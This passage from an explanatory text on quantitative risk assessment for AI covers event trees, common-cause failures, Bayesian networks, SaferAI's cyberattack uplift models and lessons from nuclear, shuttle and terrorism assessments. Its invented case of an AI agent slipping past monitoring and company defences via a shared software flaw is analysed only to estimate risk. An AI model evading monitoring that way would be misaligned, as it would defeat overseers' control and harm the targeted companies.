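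The sceptics, at 0.001, and the concerned group, at 0.25, could even have agreed on the evidence for catastrophe. If the sceptics meant [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group meant [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they disagreed only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doubts this, because the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Finding out would have required asking the experts another question.

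Combining such answers is harder than recording them. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because two independent people have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, Belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule, a standard one, and 3% under Yager's, which treats the conflict between experts as ignorance. These rules assume independent evidence. When experts have read the same papers, something closer to an average is more appropriate, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 17%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

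In an invented example, two specialists both put the yearly chance of the $1.1 billion break-in at 1%, but the first means [0.01, 0.99, 0] and the second means [0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99]. Based on the probabilities alone, the developer should pay up to $11 million a year for a measure that prevents the break-in. The three numbers also show that the second specialist might change her mind after a few weeks of testing the backups. The developer should probably pay for those tests before it buys an expensive measure on her advice.

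Belief and Plausibility don't settle how much the developer should spend on prevention. Multiplying the damage by the second specialist's Belief gives $110,000, while using her Plausibility gives about $1.09 billion. Almost any new danger that nobody understands will have a Plausibility near 1, so a developer would pay for nearly every precaution if it acted on Plausibility and almost none if it acted on Belief. The conversion to a probability is also disputable. Lohn's formula leaves out the second specialist's ignorance and gives 1%, but splitting that ignorance evenly between "will happen" and "won't happen" would give about 50%.

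Ordinary probability can also distinguish these specialists. Priors equivalent to one event in 100 years and to 100 events in 10,000 years both give 1% a year. If a break-in happened next year, the first estimate would double to about 2% and the second would hardly change. Lohn fairly objects that analysts can rarely justify the structure such distributions impose, but his three numbers are also guesses, and forecasters have had less practice making them.

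His simplest recommendation, which needs none of the mathematics, is that decision-makers ask how likely a harm is, how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does something similar, using words such as "likely" for probability and a separate scale for its confidence in a finding. The extra questions take a few minutes, and if a specialist answers "1%, but I have almost nothing to go on", the developer knows what to investigate next.

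## Calculating a risk from its parts

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a specialist estimates each part of a risk separately and then multiplies the estimates. To estimate the yearly chance of a billion-dollar break-in directly, she would have to judge the agent, the monitoring, the company's defences and the backups all at once.

Suppose the developer has improved its test environments, so its agents now get into other companies' systems four times a year instead of 20. (All figures for this case are still invented.) With the event tree's four probabilities, for missed monitoring, failed defences, access to a critical system and damage above $1 billion, the expected rate of disasters is

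4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0012 a year

or about one every 830 years.

Anyone who doubts this result can say which of the five numbers is wrong, which is impossible with a single overall guess. The developer can also see how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. Halving any one of the numbers halves the risk, so the developer should start with whichever is easiest to halve. But multiplying the numbers can give a very wrong result even when each one, taken alone, is accurate.

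### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities along an event tree is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. But people tend to test safeguards one at a time, and may not check whether the monitoring and the company's defences would fail at the same time.

Suppose the developer and the company use the same security software, and 10% of the time it has a flaw that the agent can exploit. The flaw is a **common cause**, a single condition that makes several safeguards fail together.

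| What goes wrong | Average | With the flaw | Without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misses the agent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.233 |
| The company's defences fail | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.144 |
| The agent reaches a critical system | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.022 |
| Product of the four | 0.0003 | 0.0945 | 0.00004 |

The averages are the same as before. For monitoring, for example, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.233 = 0.3. Separate tests of the four steps would therefore give exactly the numbers in the original tree, and nobody would notice a problem. But the correct rate is now

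4 × (0.1 × 0.0945 + 0.9 × 0.00004) ≈ 0.038 a year

or about one disaster every 26 years. That is some 32 times the first answer, and more than 99% of it comes from the tenth of the time when the flaw is present.

The flaw also changes what the developer should prioritize. Removing it would cut the risk more than 200-fold, while adding a fifth safeguard that failed one time in ten, independently of the others, would cut the risk tenfold. A fifth safeguard that ran on the same software might reduce the risk very little.

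In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core-cooling systems, even though they were meant to back one another up. Operators had to cool the reactor by other means.

Engineers often allow for common causes of failure by assuming that a fixed share of one component's failures also affects an identical component. Suppose two backup generators each fail once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 5% of the failures are shared, both fail together about once in 1,700 attempts. Nuclear engineers can estimate that share from the records of many similar generators. An AI developer would need a comparable record of its own safeguards failing, and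 might have to run drills to collect one.

Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. An assessor who sees many small probabilities multiplied together should ask what could make several of them large at once. A good first check is whether two safeguards rely on the same staff, supplier, network or AI model.

### Monte Carlo simulation

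The five numbers are also uncertain, and a single answer of 0.0012 doesn't show how uncertain the result is. A **Monte Carlo simulation** repeats the calculation many times with different inputs:

1. Describe each input as a range, with some values more plausible than others.
2. Draw one value at random for each input.
3. Multiply the values.
4. Repeat thousands of times and look at the spread of the results.

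Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the five true values lies between half and twice her estimate. If she treats the errors as independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results will fall between about 0.00025 and 0.0057 a year. The average will be about 0.0019, more than 50% higher than the product of her best estimates. Doubling a number adds more than halving it subtracts, so the high results raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

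The errors may not be independent. If one optimistic specialist supplied all five estimates and every true value is twice as high, the calculated risk is too low by a factor of 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues allowed for this by drawing all the inputs for each run from the same expert. This keeps an optimist's estimates together and a pessimist's together, so the spread of the results better reflects the uncertainty.

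Running a calculation more times doesn't account for anything it leaves out. If the analyst doesn't know about the flaw in the shared software, ten million runs will give her a very precise estimate that still omits the risk from that flaw.

### Bayesian networks

The analyst could include the flaw in the calculation with a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of uncertain events in which an arrow runs from each event to the events it influences. The analyst gives every event a probability for each combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Here, "the flaw is present" would have an arrow to each of the four steps, and the network would reproduce the figure of 0.038.

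The analyst can also reason backwards from what has happened. The flaw is present 10% of the time, but if monitoring misses an agent, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.3, or 30%. It rises to about 68% if the company's defences then fail too, and to 95% if the agent also reaches a critical system. A security team that knew this would check the shared software after the second failure instead of treating the two failures as bad luck.

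Evidence from tests and incidents can revise experts' first guesses in the same way. For this reason, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks to people who set limits on AI risk. It notes that few people in AI risk management have explored them.

A network also helps when several routes lead to the same harm. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

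1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Suppose an agent has two routes that both need the same stolen login, which it obtains 10% of the time. With the login, each route independently succeeds half the time. Each route has a 5% chance overall, and the formula for independent routes gives a 9.75% chance that at least one succeeds. But both fail without the login, so the actual chance is 10% × 75%, or 7.5%. The formula overstates the risk when routes share a step. Safeguards that share a weakness are less protective than they appear, because they can fail together.

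This method can require a large number of probabilities. An event with four yes-or-no influences needs 16, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts. Analysts therefore leave some arrows out, and they should be able to defend the assumption behind each omission.

### SaferAI's six steps

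The most detailed public attempt to calculate AI risks in this way comes from SaferAI, the non-profit whose grid of attackers and targets appeared earlier. Murray and colleagues set out the method in six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios**, such as a ransomware gang attacking a small company.
2. **Split each scenario into four factors:** the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Split the chance of success further, into the steps of the attack.
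3. **Estimate the baseline**, meaning the value of each factor when attackers get no useful help from AI, from past cases and crime statistics.
4. **Choose an indicator** of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a hacking benchmark.
5. **Estimate the uplift**, by asking experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. **Combine the factors** in a Bayesian network with a Monte Carlo simulation.

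Multiplying the four factors gives the expected damage per year. In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, which comes to $20 million a year. If AI increases each factor by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about five. Modest help at every stage can therefore greatly increase the total harm, and an assessor who looked at only one factor would miss this.

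The third step is the best supported, since attacks without AI have a long history. To test whether their reviewer was paying attention, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, including three they had falsified and justified with made-up reasons. He objected to all three. This was a good test, but it involved only one expert.

For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely damage is $50 million and the range runs from $10 million to $1 billion (invented figures), the average is about $202 million. Murray and colleagues point out that experts tend to report the most likely value when asked for a best guess, and that multiplying such values together is statistically unsound. In this example, using the most likely value instead of the average would understate the damage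 factor alone about fourfold.

In Murray and colleagues' network, the benchmark score acts as a shared cause, because a more capable AI system may help at several stages of an attack. But they made two simplifications. They did not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people will probably try an attack that works. They also set to zero the term that normally covers routes nobody has modelled. The developer in the invented case made this allowance for missing scenarios when it raised its estimate from 3 to 4 in 10,000.

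### From a benchmark score to a probability

The fifth step is the hardest to justify. A benchmark measures whether an AI system can solve set problems, and someone has to judge what the results imply for crime. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one stage of one attack in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company by email and now has to create malware that works there.

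The researchers took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each task, experts in cybersecurity and AI estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the group's chance without AI at 25%.

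| AI system available to the group | Chance of creating working malware |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Best models of early 2025 | 30–35% |
| One that can solve the hardest Cybench tasks | 40–65% |

If everything else in the attack stayed the same, the whole risk would rise in proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of early 2025 and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger system. However, the evidence for these figures is thin. Seven experts answered every question, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the questions, and the rest disagreed widely. The estimates also assumed that the criminals had full use of the AI system, so a developer's safeguards could make the real uplift smaller.

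### Nine models of cyberattacks

For their nine full scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which contains 40 real software weaknesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The scenario of a ransomware attack on a small company required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts only for that one. For the other eight, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds.

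The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur email fraud had the largest relative increase. No single factor explained the results across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Expected damage and uncertainty were both significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

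In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large company, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated specialists argued that the tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. That may be true, but part of the apparent reduction came from the method. The researchers found that the AI model often gave a narrower and more even range than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

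In the one scenario that also had human estimates, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low. Some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the AI model's. The size of the gap is unknown for the eight scenarios without human estimates.

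Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and other weaknesses support that advice. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, yet the largest relative increase was for email fraud. The models also assume that defenders do not improve. The ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not how bad the worst attacks could be. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the total when losses have a heavy tail. Estimating the chance of a single $1 billion loss would require a separate model of extreme attacks.

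It might be better to ask experts for the total instead of the parts. Experts estimating total damage can allow for things the factors leave out, such as a government stepping in once losses become severe. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, a disagreement that doesn't show up in the calculation. But people who estimate a total may each have a different attack in mind. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on AI risks with known answers. An assessor could ask experts for both the parts and the total, and treat a large difference between the calculated and estimated totals as a sign that the model has left something out.

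Explicit numbers have the advantage that they can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, someone should review the model. That test is fair but slow, because the public data on breaches are poor.

### What a laboratory trial can supply

Experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological attacks have no similar record, so experts must reason about attacks that have not occurred. It recommends including specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, as well as people who can interpret benchmarks. Their estimates for each stage can then be multiplied in the same way.

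An uplift trial can replace one of those guesses with a measurement. Researchers give some people access to AI, give a similar group everything except the AI, and compare how many succeed. A randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

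These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer success would have noticeably changed the result. By a rough calculation, the AI group's success rate was 0.8 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The trial is good evidence that those models did not give novices a very large benefit, but it provides only weak evidence about smaller effects.

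The individual tasks provided more data because many people completed some of them. When those tasks were pooled, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack needed three such steps and the same uplift, estimated at 1.4, applied to each. The combined uplift would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, with an interval from 0.4 to 18. The true uplift could reach 18 only if novices were bad at all three steps to begin with, because no chance of success can exceed 100%. Even so, a moderate uncertainty about one step becomes a much larger one about the whole attack, and an analyst who multiplied only the 1.4s would conceal it.

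A trial also measures only part of the risk. It doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, or how many people would die. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, have tried to link trial results to the overall risk. They ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The answer still depends on judgement, but it starts from a quantity that a trial could measure.

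The result applies to novices and to models from mid-2025. A trial takes months, so newer models will usually be in use by the time its results appear. No realistic trial is possible for some attackers, since researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers and watch them attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI.

### The nuclear record

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has its longest track record in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It examined two American plants in detail and applied the results to about 100.

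In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Its reasons included poor data, weak statistics and the difficulty of accounting for common causes of failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island.

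The Three Mile Island accident improved the study's reputation by showing that its analysis was useful even though its numbers were in dispute. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, routine faults and human error contributed more to the risk. In the accident, a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

The estimated rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years fits the American record better than the record abroad. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total. At the estimated rate, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.25, and the chance of at least one would be about 22%, so the one that has happened is not very surprising.

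Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the same rate would predict one meltdown. Power plants have had five major meltdowns, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If meltdowns were independent, the probability of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting those as one accident gives a total of three accidents, and the probability of three or more is about 8%. The estimate could therefore look either refuted or slightly optimistic, depending on whether one counts reactors or accidents.

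The comparison is also a little unfair, because Chernobyl had a very different design from the two plants in the study. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors by a factor of three to five. That is a respectable error for a first attempt at measuring the risk of an event that nobody could count, and Lewis's group had warned about this kind of error.

We can't assume that estimates for AI will be as accurate. The analysts of 1975 had failure records for pumps and valves, and reactors changed slowly enough that people could correct the estimates as they gained experience. An AI developer may replace its agents several times before it learns how often the first ones failed.

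### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman observed that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

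By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate. It is compatible with any risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so it does not show that the engineers' estimate was exactly right.

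Counting flights before the disaster could not have settled the argument. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 safe flights before it were only enough to rule out a risk above about 1 in 8. Someone choosing between the two figures in 1985 could have asked where each came from. The engineers were reasoning from parts they had seen crack, leak and wear out, while Feynman could find no such basis for 1 in 100,000.

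Neither figure came from a full PRA, so this history does not show that PRA works. It does show that a competent organisation with strong reasons to want the truth can still produce an estimate that is a thousand times too low. An assessor who receives a developer's own risk figure should ask whether the people who run the tests would give the same one.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed making that assumption explicit. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

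P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose the developer calculates a risk of 0.0012 a year but admits a 10% chance that it has overlooked a common cause like the flaw in the shared software, which would make the true figure 0.038. Then

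0.0012 × 0.9 + 0.038 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0049 a year

or about one disaster every 200 years. The possible mistake contributes more than three times as much as the calculation.

The effect is greater for very small calculated risks, like the specialist's one in 100,000 earlier. The developer might add safeguards until its calculation gave one in a million. But if there were a 1% chance that its argument was unsound, and a 1 in 20 chance of disaster in that case, the total risk would still be about 1 in 2,000. Adding another safeguard would barely change that total.

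Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write that an argument can fail because its theory is false, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, is an example of a false theory. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, because they wrongly believed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no significant part. Scientists in the same weapons programme had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Careful physicists can evidently get such questions wrong, which is a reason to leave room for error even in a very strong argument.

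The formula requires estimates of the chance that the argument is unsound and of the risk if it is, and there may be little evidence for either. A critic who picks large enough values can make any activity look dangerous. The first estimate should therefore be based on something like how often outside reviewers find serious errors in similar assessments, and the second on something like how likely experts thought the harm was before they saw the calculation.

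As with the allowance for missing scenarios, a rough value is better than none. For the developer with a calculated risk of one in a million, the best use of the next month is probably to let an outside team look for mistakes in its argument. If the team's work reduced the chance that the argument is unsound from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

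## Planning for attackers and outbreaks that have no reliable frequency

The calculations for reactors and shuttles assume that a part's chance of failing does not depend on how reliable anyone thinks it is. But a burglar who learns which door the guards consider safest may choose that door, so the chance of a break-in there depends partly on the guards' assessment.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes two imaginary attackers who know how the defender has ranked the possible attacks. The first picks an attack from the middle of the list, because guards may be ready for those at the top and those at the bottom would probably fail. Ranking an attack at the top therefore makes him less likely to try it. The second has no idea what would work, so he attempts whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The defender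 will then seem to have predicted the attack correctly, even if the ranking was random.

### The US bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to compare the risks of terrorists releasing 28 biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses. Its analysts drew a 17-step event tree for each agent, according to an interim review by the National Academies. Experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions. The results were meant to guide spending on defence.

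The department had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the work. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Its main objection was that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans, so the probability that they choose a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

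The committee also found faults that would have mattered for a natural hazard:

- The analysts had miscalculated the expected number of attacks.
- Their model of how disease spreads was more detailed than the data on any of the 28 agents could support.
- They reported only relative risks. A reader might learn that one agent was twice as risky as another, but not whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

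The committee considered probability itself suited to the task. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security promised to incorporate the input that was credible and substantiated.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended PRA for terrorism in 2010. They multiplied three quantities:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

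They called the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, storms or faulty machines. This is a reasonable defence of using probabilities, because a government has to divide its budget before it knows what terrorists will do. However, it doesn't show that the defender's probabilities will lead to a good division.

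The formula's probabilities depend on how the attacker decides. A patient attacker who waits until he is almost sure to succeed will attack less often, but each attack will be more likely to succeed. An analyst who doesn't know how patient the attacker is cannot estimate either probability well.

### What the attacker might find out

Brown and Cox give an invented example with two possible attacks, A and B, on different cities. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected city. Both sides believe A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. The attacker can attempt only one and cares only about succeeding. The defender can either protect one city heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack on either city to 200,000.

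The best defence depends on what the attacker can discover before he chooses. These are the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | He can find out whether B will work | He can find out about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect against both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

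A planner using a conventional assessment would expect attack B and protect only against it, which is the right choice if the attacker learns nothing more. But if the attacker can test B in advance, there is a 40% chance that he will discover it won't work and switch to A, which the city isn't protected against. Splitting the protection between A and B would then result in 36,000 fewer expected deaths.

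Brown and Cox recommend **robust optimisation**, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here, that means splitting the protection, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000. However, splitting doubles the expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing.

They also argue that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because an attacker who learns that neither plan will work may not attack. In their example, better information reduces attempts but increases successful attacks. An attacker who has to guess always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can research both plans, the chance that he attacks falls to 72%, but every attack succeeds.

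Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox invented these success rates for two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Elite | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Ordinary | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

Both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the first row only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushed everyone towards type B, each group's success rate could roughly double. The increase might be smaller, because the 11 targets against which the elite used type B may have been unusually easy.

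In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox quote Ezell's reply that they had merely "repackaged" limitations his own article had identified. Ezell also suggested that intelligence analysts could account for terrorists' knowledge when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox answered that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows something the analysts do not, such as which attacks the elite carried out. Analysts can still allow for such gaps by considering several things the attacker might know, as in the earlier table.

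### Working out the attacker's best choice

A game model treats the attacker as someone who chooses the best available option. In one of the three alternatives that the National Research Council's committee proposed, the defender first invests in protection that the attacker can see. The attacker then picks his best response, and the defender limits the damage with whatever those investments provided.

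The first two stages are easy to work through with Brown and Cox's figures. This time, suppose the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible.

- If the defender protects against B, attack A offers 300,000 expected deaths and B only 60,000, so he chooses A.
- If the defender protects against A, he chooses B, with 600,000 expected deaths.
- If the defender protects against both lightly, he chooses B, with 120,000.

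The defender should therefore protect against both. The probability of each attack followed from the attacker's aim and the defences, so nobody had to guess it.

The analyst still has to guess the attacker's aim. When the attacker cared only about succeeding and could learn nothing more, protecting against B was the best defence. Against an attacker who wants the most deaths, the same choice leads to 300,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000. Real groups may lack the information or discipline to find their best option, and terrorists often prefer methods they already know. An analyst should therefore consider several plausible aims and check whether the same defence does well against all of them.

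### Attacks that nuclear plants must withstand

Planners can also require defences to withstand a specified severe event, called a **reference scenario**, without estimating how likely it is. For American nuclear plants, this is the **design basis threat**, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. Plants must be able to repel it with "high assurance", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

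The public version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, covers attackers with military training who are willing to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider, and may attack through several entrances at once. Plants must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The rule does not state the number of attackers.

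In the 1990s the standard for nuclear plants assumed three attackers, plus one insider who would provide information but not fight, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That number had barely changed since the 1970s, when officials assumed that the authorities would detect any larger conspiracy. On September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers carried out a conspiracy that the authorities had failed to stop. Planners who use a reference scenario therefore still have to judge what is plausible, and a plant that fully meets its standard may be unprepared if the standard is out of date.

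The Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened the requirements in 2003 and 2007. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found the revision process generally logical. But the commission's staff had changed some recommendations, including some about weapons, after the industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further study of intelligence. The GAO was concerned that the changes appeared to reflect what plants could afford to defend against rather than what terrorists could do. The commission has since separated the staff who collect industry feedback from those who assess the threat. The 2007 rule still left out attacks from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*.

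Defenses against a design basis threat can be tested. Every three years, each plant faces a mock attack by an outside force that tries to reach and damage vital equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). But when GAO observed three of these tests, it found that guards in one may have learned details of the plan beforehand.

The company in the invented case could use the same approach. Its reference attacker might be an agent as skilled as the best on the market, with one employee's login and 48 hours before anyone notices it. A hired team could play that attacker every year and see whether any backups survive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposes something similar for developers protecting their models from theft, with five levels of security for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. A developer would need to update such standards much more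 often than nuclear regulators did, because attack capabilities that only states have may be on the market within a year.

### Asking insurers about attacks that have not happened

After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme in which the government shares very large losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to estimate what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the government should copy this exercise for AI.

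In the scenario for 2026, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, use malware to disable a large cloud-computing provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and the kinds of building it affects. Insurers then estimate losses such as property damage, business interruption and disability claims, and work out how much the government would have to pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

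More than 700 insurers seem to have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar 2023 exercise by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Carpenter and colleagues put the programme's spending at $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could use many of the same skills, since an insurer can estimate the cost of a week-long cloud computing outage whether a terrorist or an AI agent caused it.

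The exercise measures how bad an event would be, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting (assessing and pricing a risk) to discourage exaggerated fears by giving less emphasis to implausible disasters. But an estimate of losses alone cannot do that, because the estimate can be enormous even when the event is impossible.

An insurer also reports only what its own policies would pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude AI and a lack of data on the frequency and size of losses. If every insurer excluded damage by AI agents, insurers would estimate their losses from the invented break-in at zero, even though the company would still have lost $1.1 billion. An AI exercise should therefore include estimates of total losses as well as insured ones.

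Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be too large for an exercise like the Treasury's, because it could be global or set off other catastrophes. But they argue that nobody will know until someone tries, and point out that many experts considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme that does use probabilities. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Barry Ezell who defended PRA for terrorism.) One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would then begin another round.

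*Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round moves some from the last group into the second, where underwriters can examine them. Its basic model comes from insurance. If N events happen in a period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

An average of past losses leaves out kinds of events that have not happened yet and, if the record is short, usually leaves out rare, enormous losses too. The underwriters' estimates are meant to account for these missing events.

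Separating the teams is sensible, because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did the same when it moved industry feedback away from its threat assessors. But the underwriters would have no more past cases to work from than anyone else. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that the process improves on counting past events, under assumptions they consider reasonable, but this doesn't show that real underwriters would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe correctly.

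### Four centuries of epidemics

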